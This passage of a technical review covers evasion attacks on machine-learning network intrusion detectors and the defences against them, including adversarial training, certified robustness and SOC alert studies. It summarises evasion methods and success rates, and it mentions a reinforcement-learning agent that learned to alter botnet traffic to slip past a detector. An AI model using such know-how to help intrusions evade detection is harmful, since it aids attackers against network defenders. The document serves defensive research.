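In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious traffic until the detector's score for it falls below the alert threshold. This works on the detector as it stands, whereas poisoning takes effect only after the detector retrains on corrupted traffic. The altered traffic must still cross the network and carry out the attack, and researchers disagree about how often a real attacker could achieve this while evading detection.

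### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Let z be the packets of an attack and φ the software that turns them into features, so that x = φ(z). The simplest version of the problem leaves out the packets. The attacker looks for the change δ to the features that gives the lowest score:

minimise s(x + δ), with δ in Ω

Ω is the set of permitted changes, for example those that move no feature by more than a fixed amount. The attack succeeds if the score drops below the threshold τ. An attacker with a copy of a neural-network detector can easily compute this feature-space attack, because the network's gradient gives the direction to move each feature.

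Nobody can send a list of features over a network, though. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore state the problem for the real object, in this case the packets. The attacker chooses a transformation T:

minimise s(φ(T(z))), with T(z) satisfying Γ

Γ stands for four constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their own attack on Android malware, but the constraints also apply to traffic:

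- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. An intruder on an infected laptop can delay the laptop's packets or send extra ones, but does not control the server's replies.
- **Preserved semantics.** The attack must still work. Password guessing at one guess a month would probably escape notice, but it would also be useless.
- **Plausibility.** The result has to look normal to a person who inspects it.
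- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever happens to the traffic before the model sees it. A firewall that discards malformed packets defeats any evasion that depends on them.

In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last constraint with "absent artifacts", which presumably means that the alteration should leave no traces that a simple check could find.

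### Why a change in features may match no packets

The two problems differ because φ is not invertible. Many packet sequences produce the same features, and some lists of features correspond to no packet sequence. Suppose a temperature sensor sends 10 packets of 500 bytes over two seconds, and an attacker wants its flow record to show 20 packets. The table compares changing only the packet count in the record with sending 10 more packets of 100 bytes in the same two seconds.

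| Feature | Original | One number edited | Ten real packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Standard deviation of packet size (bytes) | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Mean gap between packets (seconds) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The edited record is impossible, since 20 packets with a mean of 500 bytes would total 10,000 bytes. The real packets change all six features. The detector therefore scores x + δ + η instead of x + δ, where η is the unplanned changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These changes come from the constraints, not the gradient, so they can raise the score as easily as lower it. A detector that treats high packet rates as a sign of scanning might score the altered sensor's traffic as more suspicious than the original.

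An attack with real packets can therefore succeed only if some permitted change to the features evades the detector. Finding such a change does not guarantee a real attack, because the attacker may be unable to produce packets with those features. An attacker can make almost any permitted change to the pixels of an image, but has less control over the features of traffic.

The first half of that result depends on Ω containing every change that real packets could cause. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still attacks normalised features directly, with changes of at most 0.1, and acknowledges that some of these changes may match no real flow. It treats its own result as an upper bound on vulnerability, which seems too strong because a real attacker may be able to add enough packets to move some features by far more than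 0.1.

### What the attacker knows

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) ask what an attacker who already controls a machine on the network could find out about the detector. The table lists attackers from most to least knowledgeable.

| What the attacker has | What it would take |
|---|---|
| The model | Access to the machine that runs the detector, and readable code on it |
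| The training data | Access to a protected data store, often the vendor's |
| Scores | Access to the detector's console or logs, normally reserved for administrators |
| Alerts or blocks only | A system that visibly blocks what it detects, or a private copy of the same product |
| No feedback | General knowledge of which features such detectors use |

Apruzzese and colleagues consider the last case the most realistic. An intruder who had taken over the detector would have little need to change traffic subtly. They also point out that a normal alert goes to an analyst, so the attacker learns nothing from it until somebody reacts.

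Repeated testing is also risky because each trial sends more suspicious traffic. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that attacks that see only the detector's final decision often need many queries. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) proposes using indirect signs instead, such as response times and processor load. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) says that these signs also vary with network load and hardware, and that collecting them requires prolonged access to the network.

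Evasion is much easier when attackers can test a detector as often as they like. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study of the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which runs on the user's own computer. The researchers could try any number of pages, and they disguised one so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A network detector normally runs on a separate, protected machine, which makes this kind of testing harder.

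### Measured evasion

Only a few of the nearly 40 attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues list alter traffic instead of features. In one, Wu and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to add redundant data to botnet packets from the CTU13 recording. The agent received the detector's output, and almost 80% of its altered samples escaped detection after only dozens of queries. In another, Aiken and Scott-Hayward assumed that the attacker gets no feedback and knows only some of the features. Their changes to packet contents reduced the detection rate on CIC-IDS2017 from 99.9% to 70%.

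Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, measured how much it helps an attacker to know the detector's features. Their attacker never queries the detector, but trains a substitute and relies on traffic that fools the substitute also fooling the original. The target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of small neural networks, and the traffic came from Kitsune's own test recordings and CIC-IDS2017. The limits were 0.5 for added packets and 5 for elapsed time, apparently as ratios to the original traffic. The table shows the share of previously detected malicious packets that went undetected after the changes.

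| Features known | Botnet | Fuzzing | SSDP flood | Port scan | Password guessing | Distributed flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 53% | 36% | 50% | 33% |
| Half | 99% | 99% | 69% | 73% | 52% | 41% |
| Three quarters | 99% | 98% | 83% | 77% | 60% | 50% |
| All | 99% | 99% | 79% | 98% | 72% | 56% |

Knowing the detector's features helped the attacker most with port scans. With botnet traffic, knowing more than half of them made hardly any difference. The distributed flood was hard to hide because its original traffic was so far from normal. Altering it cut its anomaly scores by more than 99.99%, but 44% of the packets still scored above the detection threshold.

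Evasion rates also depended on the detector and its features. When the attacker used botnet traffic and knew all the features, evasion was 99% against Kitsune's model but 34% against an isolation forest using the same packet-level features. When Kitsune's model used flow features instead, evasion fell to 39%.

"None" in the first row refers only to the features. The attacker also needs benign traffic for comparison. Han and colleagues supplied this traffic, apparently from the same recordings, but an intruder on one laptop might see only that laptop's traffic.

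In the most recent study, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) restricted the attacker further, letting it change only the timing of its own packets, without queries, a substitute model or benign traffic. The detectors summarised each flow in two-second windows, so a small shift in timing could move a packet into a different window and change the features of both. Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack on two industrial recordings, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection when timing changes were limited to one second.

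| Traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest figures come from slow attacks that hold connections open with few packets, but these figures overstate the danger. Some windows were counted as escaping detection only because the change left them empty. Their packets had moved to a neighbouring window, where the detector could still flag them. The detectors also had only five features, and three of them measured time directly, which favours an attack on timing. On ToN-IoT, detection of scans, password guessing and both kinds of denial of service was almost unaffected.

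Neither Han and colleagues nor Ennaji and colleagues include the false-positive rate among their measures, which makes their evasion rates hard to interpret. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but also makes evasion easier, since the attacker doesn't have to lower the traffic's score as far. A detector with a threshold high enough to keep false alarms manageable on a network with 10 million flows a day might therefore be easier to evade than the ones in these tests.

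### Whether such attacks are realistic

ElShehaby and Matrawy argue that most published attacks are impractical because outsiders cannot access the feature vector, cannot see the detector's outputs, and are likely to break their own attack when they alter its packets. They add that regular retraining makes a detector even harder to evade because the attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated.

The argument about feature vectors is sound but applies only to feature-space attacks. The argument about the detector's outputs holds when the detector only alerts analysts, but it is weaker when the system blocks traffic automatically. It does not apply to the attacks by Han and colleagues or Ennaji and colleagues, which do not need those outputs.

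In discussing whether altered traffic still works as an attack, elShehaby and Matrawy rely on a 2023 survey that found no proper evaluation of the question. Han and colleagues had tested this two years before that survey by replaying original and altered traffic on virtual machines. The altered botnet scan found the same eight open devices as the original. They reported that the final effect was unchanged in all six cases, but the floods lost some bandwidth, which may matter for an attack that depends on volume. Ennaji and colleagues kept packet contents and order the same, but they changed timestamps in recorded traffic and did not run the delayed attacks.

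To test retraining, elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker a full copy of the model and direct control of the features. Using the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, they retrained three detectors daily on samples of all the data so far. They attacked each detector with feature changes computed for the first day's model. The table shows detection rates under projected gradient descent, a standard multi-step attack.

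| Detector | Unaltered traffic | Altered, same model | Altered, retrained one day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Retraining helped, though the ordinary neural network still missed a tenth of the altered attacks. False-positive rates before the attack, calculated from the published precision and recall, were about 0.5%. The size of the permitted change is not stated, so it is hard to say how demanding the test was.

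The accuracy figures that elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise overstate how well altered traffic evades detection. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58% before retraining, but it still caught 92% of the malicious flows. The test also altered benign flows, which an attacker trying to hide has no reason to do, and the network flagged about 75% of them. These false alarms caused most of the loss in accuracy.

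More importantly, the test covers only attackers who rely on an old copy of the model. Retraining the model doesn't hinder attackers who never had a copy. elShehaby and Matrawy accept this for attackers who make random changes to traffic, on which they expect retraining to have little effect. An attacker with a substitute model could also retrain it on newer traffic, if any is available.

The successful attacks with real packets rest on assumptions that favour the attacker too. The detectors stayed fixed, nobody investigated the alerts, and no second defence was in place. A high evasion rate for single packets or windows also doesn't guarantee that a whole intrusion goes unnoticed. If an intrusion takes 20 flows and each has an independent 83% chance of passing, all 20 pass only about 2% of the time. At 99% each, the chance is about 82%. However, analysts may overlook a single real alert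 among many false ones.

Some attacks presented as needing little knowledge of the target need a lot. In 2023, Debicha and colleagues published an attack that trains a substitute model on traffic captured from infected machines. elShehaby and Matrawy accept most of its design as practical, but object that it assumes the attacker has half of the target's training data.

### Switching tool, protocol or pace

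An attacker may be able to avoid a classifier just by using a new variant of malware that resembles nothing in the training data, as Apruzzese and colleagues noted in 2021. In a 2022 position paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients", and they could not identify one who did.

Viegas and colleagues' random forest missed most new attacks, although nobody had designed them to avoid it. Switching protocol should also make attacks harder to detect. If malware stops contacting its controller through web requests and uses DNS look-ups instead, the port, packet sizes and timing all change at once. An anomaly detector might still flag the infected machine if it suddenly makes far more look-ups than before.

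Changing pace is the simplest option, and Han and colleagues tested a version of it as a baseline. Randomly spreading out the botnet's packets, without a model, got 63% of the previously detected packets past Kitsune, compared with 99% for the computed attack. Random spreading worked on only 10% when Kitsune's model used flow features and on 0.2% against the isolation forest. A slower pace also delays the attacker. At one port a minute, scanning all 65,535 ports on one machine takes about 45 days.

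Attackers who alter traffic without any knowledge of the detector may make malicious flows easier to detect, and without feedback they can't tell whether they have. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi altered packets this way in 2024 by adding random padding, which elShehaby and Matrawy regard as the most practical kind of attack.

AI systems that run attacks could reduce the human effort needed for trial and error by choosing tools, adjusting settings and starting again on their own. Wu and colleagues' agent is an early, narrow example. It learned to alter botnet traffic by itself, but it needed to see the detector's verdicts. The 2026 studies by Ennaji and colleagues and by elShehaby and Matrawy involve neither AI-run attacks nor active defenders, so they don't show how much faster an AI-run attack would adapt or whether its extra attempts would get it detected.

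## Defences against altered traffic and what they guarantee

Most of those evasion tests used unhardened detectors. A defender who expects evasion can train the detector on altered flows, rely on features that an attacker cannot easily change, add a second model to detect signs of alteration, or average the detector's decisions over random noise. Any such defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it, because a defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to get around it.

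Defensive distillation, a well-known defence proposed by Papernot and colleagues, trains a second neural network on the probabilities that a first network produces, instead of on fixed labels, so that the score changes more gradually with the input. Carlini and Wagner then showed that distilled networks resist targeted attacks no better than unprotected ones, as Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues recount in *TAD* (2022).

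### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss ℓ on recorded flows. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each flow:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Ω of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the change δ to the traffic that does the most damage against a fixed detector, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing the detector that keeps this worst-case damage as low as possible.

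In a simple example of one round, a detector uses two features and scores each flow with the logistic function of 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. A malicious flow with features (1, 0.5) gets a score of 82%. Each feature may change by up to 0.2.

1. **Attack.** Both weights are positive, so the worst change lowers both features, to (0.8, 0.3). The score drops to 71%.
2. **Update.** The altered flow keeps its label, "malicious". One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to 2.23 and 1.09 and the constant to −0.71, and the altered flow now scores 80%.
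3. **Repeat.** The next round searches again, because the worst change depends on the weights.

Benign flows in the same round shift the weights in the opposite direction, which keeps the detector from flagging everything. No simple formula gives the worst-case change for a neural network, so training uses a method such as projected gradient descent to search for it. With ten search steps per update, training takes roughly 11 times as long as it would without the search.

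Adversarial training guarantees nothing, because its search for harmful changes to traffic may miss the worst one. Debicha and colleagues also describe a "blind spot", where the detector may remain weak against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. They add that retraining on altered flows can reduce performance on ordinary traffic.

Han and colleagues tested a simpler version on Kitsune. They computed a set of evasive feature lists, gave them the correct label and retrained on 80% of them. This gave very limited protection against altered packets, and the protection varied between attacks. They argue that this is because retraining makes evasive features harder to compute but does not stop altered packets from exploiting vulnerable features. The full procedure might do better because it searches again after every update.

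### Features the attacker cannot control

If x₁ in the example came from the server's replies, the attacker could lower only x₂, and the score would fall to 79% instead of 71%. This protection requires no special training, but it is incomplete because the attacker can usually change the server's reply by changing the request.

Han and colleagues simulated their own attack and measured how far the altered packets moved each feature towards an evasive value. They then deleted the 20% of features that were easiest to exploit. They report that this cut evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed F1 by no more than 5%. Debicha and colleagues are less optimistic, citing work by Apruzzese and colleagues in which removing the features open to manipulation caused more false alarms and left most detectors well below an acceptable standard.

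These findings may conflict less than they seem, because false alarms lower F1 only slightly when most of the test data are malicious. In Han and colleagues' botnet test, 8,079 of the 10,000 packets are malicious. Kitsune's precision of 98% and detection rate of 92% imply a false-positive rate of about 8%. If that rate rose to 30% and the detection rate stayed the same, F1 would only fall from 0.95 to 0.92.

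Han and colleagues do not say whether their attacker adapted to either defence. An attacker who knew which features remained could concentrate on those.

### Tree ensembles

A random forest's score is constant within small regions of feature space and jumps at their boundaries. Gradient attacks don't apply because the score has no useful gradient, so a fair test needs another kind of search. In the preprint *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro used an exact search based on a method by Kantchelian and colleagues. The method represents the forest as an optimisation problem, and a solver either finds a permitted flow that scores below the alert threshold or proves that none exists.

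The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features by at most 0.2 on a standardised logarithmic scale, enough to roughly double a typical feature's value. The solver proved that evasion was impossible for at least 99.8% of attack flows against a random forest. For XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the figure was 100.0% after rounding. With changes of up to 0.5, about a factor of five, the figures were 98.8% for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost.

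These proofs hold even if the attacker knows everything about the model, but not if the attacker can change features other than those the proofs assume. Zaro suspects, but did not check, that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker could not change.

Tree models are not robust on every feature set. Han and colleagues' altered botnet packets evaded a single decision tree 60% of the time when the tree used Kitsune's packet features and 31% of the time when it used flow features. Ennaji and colleagues' timing changes also got many attack windows past a random forest that used only five features.

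Apruzzese and colleagues adapted distillation to random forests and report that it limits evasion without reducing ordinary performance. Debicha and colleagues consider it unclear whether this version would withstand strong attacks, given what happened to distilled neural networks.

### Detecting altered inputs

A defender can also leave the intrusion detector unchanged and train another model to recognise altered flows. Debicha and colleagues copy the intrusion detector's neural network and fine-tune the copy for this task. They use several such models, each receiving part of the information that passes through the intrusion detector, and combine their decisions, for example by majority vote. Together, the models detected more altered flows than a single model did when the intrusion detector consisted of parallel networks, but the advantage was smaller when its parts ran in series.

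Their attacker knows the intrusion detector completely but knows nothing about the added models. Debicha and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that there is no standard defence an attacker could expect. That is reasonable for an attacker who never adapts, but it leaves the main question open. An attacker who knew the defence would need a change δ that satisfies two conditions,

s(x + δ) < τ and a(x + δ) < τₐ

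where a is the added model's score and τₐ its threshold. The extra condition can only reduce the number of successful changes, but without a test nobody knows by how much. The added model also raises false alarms of its own.

### Proofs based on random noise

Most of these tests only cover the attacks that researchers tried. Certified robustness instead proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision about a flow. The exact search on trees does this, but only for trees. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier f. It makes many copies of a flow x, adds random noise to every feature of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer:

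g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

The noise ε follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each feature. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that fall in the leading class and pB the share in the runner-up. The smoothed classifier g then gives the same answer for every flow within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 0.58.

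The formula follows from how much the distributions of noisy copies overlap before and after the attack. If an attacker moves the flow by a distance d, the whole distribution moves by d. At worst, the leading share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). R is the distance at which these two shares become equal. Increasing σ usually reduces pA, so it doesn't always give a larger radius.

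The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows about the detector or the noise, but it only ensures that the decision will not change. If the smoothed detector passes an attack as benign, it will also pass every version of that attack within the radius.

In practice, pA has to be estimated. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use 100 noisy copies to find the leading class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit for pA, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying 10,000 benign flows this way took 35 seconds on a server with one graphics card. That is about 290 flows a second, compared with an average of 116 on the 10-million-flow network.

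### What a radius means in packets

R is a distance in feature space, so its meaning depends on how the detector scales its features. Suppose the detector divides each feature by its standard deviation. The table uses the sensor flow from the previous section, to which an attacker adds ten packets of 100 bytes. The standard deviations are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Change | Standard deviation | Scaled change |
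|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | +10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Total bytes | +1,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | −200 | 300 | −0.67 |
| Standard deviation of packet size (bytes) | +200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Packets per second | +5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Mean gap between packets (seconds) | −0.11 | 0.5 | −0.22 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, about 1.2, which is about twice the certified radius of 0.58. If the added packets have 500 bytes each, like the originals, they don't change the mean or spread of the packet sizes, and an attacker can add up to eight and stay within the radius, compared with only one packet of 100 bytes. An alteration outside the radius may still fail to evade the detector, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

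### Certificates designed for traffic

Equal noise in every feature suits images, whose pixels share one scale. Flow features differ widely, so under equal noise the most sensitive ones limit the certified radius for all the others. BARS therefore learns a separate noise level for each feature, so that noisy copies land close to the detector's decision boundary. If wᵢ is the noise level for feature i and R₁ is the radius for noise with σ = 1, BARS certifies changes of up to wᵢR₁ when only that feature changes.

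Wang and colleagues tested certification with added noise on Kitsune, CADE and a traffic classifier called ACID. For benign flows in ACID, the average change per feature certified not to alter the classification was 0.31 with the same noise level for every feature, 0.40 with a separate level for each, and 0.48 when the shape of the noise was also adjusted.

The averages overstate the protection. Each feature's limit applies only if no other feature changes, and an attacker would target the features with the lowest limits. For one type of flood, the flexible version's limits averaged 0.19, but the limit was 0.05 for the initial TCP window size and 0.09 for the longest gap between packets. The theorem behind the flexible version also seems weaker than the one for separate noise levels. It compares the original flow under one kind of noise with the altered flow under another kind that depends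 on the alteration, so a defender who sees only the altered flow does not know which noise to use.

Wang and colleagues also retrained ACID on flows with the added noise and measured how often altered password-guessing flows evaded it. They limited changes to 0.2 per feature.

| Training | Random changes | Projected gradient descent | Changes from a generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31% | 100% | 100% |
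| With equal noise | 11% | 48% | 100% |
| With separate noise levels | 28% | 45% | 85% |
| With the flexible version | 20% | 40% | 85% |

Retraining with noise helps, but a detector that misses 85% of altered attacks is still easy to evade. Retraining can also reduce false alarms. CADE wrongly flagged 3.5% of familiar flows as new before retraining with the flexible version, and 1.9% after.

The certified radius can also help detect altered flows, which often end up just inside the benign region and so have a small radius. In a test with altered botnet flows, a radius threshold caught all of them with a precision of 95%. If the test used all the flows available, about 2.5% of benign flows also fell below the threshold, which would mean about 250,000 false alarms a day on the network with 10 million daily flows. An attacker who knew about the threshold could try to push flows further into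 the benign region.

BARS certifies changes to features, and Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to sequences. If a model reads packet sizes in order, inserting one small packet also counts as a huge change under a radius for additive changes, because it moves every later size by one position. Suppose the first four sizes are 500, 60, 1,500 and 60 bytes. If an attacker adds a 100-byte dummy packet at the front, they become 100, 500, 60 and 1,500, so every position changes, by up to 1,440 bytes.

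In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a certificate for this case and compared it with ordinary smoothing, BARS and RS-Del. Its smoothing noise imitates what attackers do to packets, so the certified region covers padding, delays and dummy packets together. In tests with six traffic models, two datasets and three kinds of attack, Yan and colleagues report significantly stronger guarantees than earlier methods. Limits on packets and delays are also much easier to interpret than a distance between features.

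Recent work extends certificates to detectors built on large language models. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) proposes a certificate that works with any classifier and describes the existing evidence for the robustness of LLM-based detectors as largely empirical.

### Robustness and the detection of new attacks

None of these guarantees covers a kind of attack that the detector has never seen. Such attacks are scarce by definition, so some researchers use altered versions of known attacks instead. Zaro originally planned to do the same, with a few new attacks as a check, but the detectors that withstood the alterations missed most of the new attacks.

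The preprint compares the two abilities in the same four models: a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and also removed addresses, ports and about 385,000 duplicate flows. Zaro set each model's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and ran everything five times with different random seeds, which changed the data samples and the models' starting points.

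In the robustness test, several search methods altered known attacks by at most 0.2, on the same scale as before. The held-out-family test measures how many flows of one attack type the model detects after it is retrained on only benign traffic and the other five types and its threshold is reset. The network and the export software stay the same, so only the attack is new. The table shows average detection rates.

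| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, strongest alteration | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| New: denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| New: distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New: port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| New: password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| New: botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
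| New: web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six new types | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The gap between robustness and the average for new attacks ranges from 24 to 72 percentage points. Part of this gap could come from the averaging, because the robustness figure pools all flows and so mostly reflects floods. But when Zaro averaged robustness over the six types too, the gap was still 23 to 66 points. Weighting the new attacks by their number of flows, which favours the easily detected floods, reduced the gap to between 15 and 57 points.

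Robustness doesn't reliably indicate which model to choose. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, yet the forest detected almost twice as large a share of the new attacks.

Results for new attacks also varied greatly between seeds. FT-Transformer detected 88% of new botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest detected more than 80% of new port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The botnet and web-attack rows are the least reliable because they have only 221 and 32 test flows per run.

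### Why the two abilities differ

An altered flow stays near the original, while a new type of attack may be somewhere else entirely. Suppose the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance around a known attack x. Then

s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − L‖δ‖

so the detector still catches the flow after any change shorter than (s(x) − τ)/L. A wide margin around known attacks makes a detector robust, but the inequality gives no useful limit for a distant flow. Suppose a detector has learned that attacks send many packets. It may stay robust when an attacker removes a few of them and still pass a port scan, whose flows can consist of one or two packets.

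Training only requires the model to separate benign traffic from the attacks it is given. Many boundaries do that equally well, but they can classify traffic differently in regions with no training data. This would explain why training on a different sample of flows could change whether a model caught a new attack.

Distributed denial of service was the exception, presumably because it resembles the ordinary denial-of-service attacks that remained in training. This resemblance didn't help the neural networks in the reverse case, and they missed about 96% of ordinary denial-of-service attacks when that type was left out. Mixing the features of two known attack types didn't produce a good substitute for new attacks. The models detected 71% to 95% of these mixtures, probably because most of them lie among the known attacks.

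Earlier studies had similar results. Zaro cites work by Sarhan and colleagues in which detectors caught most unseen types of attack but failed on some whose features differed markedly from those of the training attacks. In image recognition, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes carried over poorly to natural ones.

### Anomaly detectors, later traffic and a second dataset

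Anomaly detectors missed most of the new attacks, even though they learn only from benign traffic and so don't rely on examples of known attacks. At the same 1% false-positive rate, an isolation forest detected an average of 10.5% of attacks across the six types, and an autoencoder detected 4.6%. Their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.90, so they ranked most attacks above most benign flows. But benign traffic includes many odd flows, and few attacks scored above the threshold that only 1% of benign flows exceeded.

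Zaro also tried versions of the tree models that learn each attack type separately and flag a flow when they are not confident that it is benign. With this change, the random forest detected a smaller share of new attacks than before (67.0%), while XGBoost detected a larger share (52.7%).

The main test splits flows at random between training and testing. Zaro also trained three models on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. Their false-positive rates rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Zaro repeated the main experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three seeds. Each cell gives the detection rate for altered known attacks, then for new attacks.

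| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, split by time | 98.5% / 69.6% | 98.2% / 37.2% | 80.3% / 18.2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.8% / 83.3% | 99.1% / 71.0% | 96.3% / 28.5% |

The gap appears in every case, but its size depends heavily on the data. XGBoost detected 4% of new password-guessing flows in the first dataset and all of them in the second. The second dataset is the direct successor of the first, so it is weaker confirmation of the gap than a recording from a working network would be.

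The robustness figures also have limits because the attacks change flow features rather than packets. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke simple rules, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing eight of these rules changed the results little, but a flow that satisfies them may still have features that no sequence of packets could produce.

With changes of up to 0.5, detection fell to 18.7% for the 1D-CNN and 66.7% for FT-Transformer. Zaro treats this as a stress test, not a realistic attack, because a typical feature changes by a factor of five, so the results at the 0.2 limit matter more. For timing, however, dismissing such large changes as unrealistic may overstate the detectors' robustness, since Han and colleagues allowed their attacker about five times the original duration and reported that the attacks still worked.

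A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for a busy network, and a stricter threshold could only lower the detection rates. Zaro tested no defences, so it is unknown whether adversarial training would widen the gap by improving only robustness, or whether better methods for recognising unfamiliar traffic would narrow it.

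## Detectors in operating networks

Almost all the error rates given so far come from recorded traffic that was already labelled. On a live network, someone has to decide whether each alert was justified. This is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to alerts. Organisations rarely publish these decisions. The longest study described below covers alerts from hand-written rules rather than a learned detector, but it still shows what traffic a learned detector would face and how hard its alerts would be to check.

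### Alerts at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115.6 million alerts from the network monitor Zeek at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has over 17,000 active users and a security operations centre (SOC) of nine people. The alerts covered 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. They sorted the alerts from the last 578 days by cause. Zeek raised about 25,000 alerts a day during that period.

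| Cause | Alerts | Share | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | The SOC's forensic reports |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% | Automatic blocking, minus known benign causes |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% | Rules drawn up with two SOC analysts |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% | No clear evidence either way |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. Security firms the centre had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of these alerts. Another 2.6 million were about logging failures and were unrelated to attacks.

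The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not of intrusions. Only three attacks succeeded in this period, and one of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true-attack alerts. Without that attack, the share would have been about one alert in a million. The figure could also be too low. If one in 3,000 of the unknown alerts came from an attack that the SOC missed, the number of true-attack alerts would double.

In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server through an account with no password. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the compromised server began scanning machines elsewhere, and an analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after the alert. Yang and colleagues note that the attack could have been difficult to detect if the intruder had stayed quiet.

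At least 27% of these alerts were real if failed attempts count as attacks, but only 0.01% were if the attacker has to succeed. Nearly all the blocked attempts were scans, which benchmark datasets label as malicious. A detector that had learned those labels perfectly would flag millions of scans here, few of which an analyst needs to see. Yang and colleagues recommend that datasets separate successful attacks from failed attempts and benign triggers, and that researchers test detectors on data where attacks make up as little as 0.01% of the total.

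The results may not hold for an ordinary company. The centre lets outside researchers connect from anywhere, so both scans and legitimate connections arrive from around the world. Yang and colleagues also had no access to alerts from other tools, such as those running on individual machines.

### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate for the alarms in their own SOC, not a measurement. Other estimates varied widely. One survey participant said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

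Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these "false positives" are benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The SOC could not turn off the rule without losing protection against real attacks of that kind.

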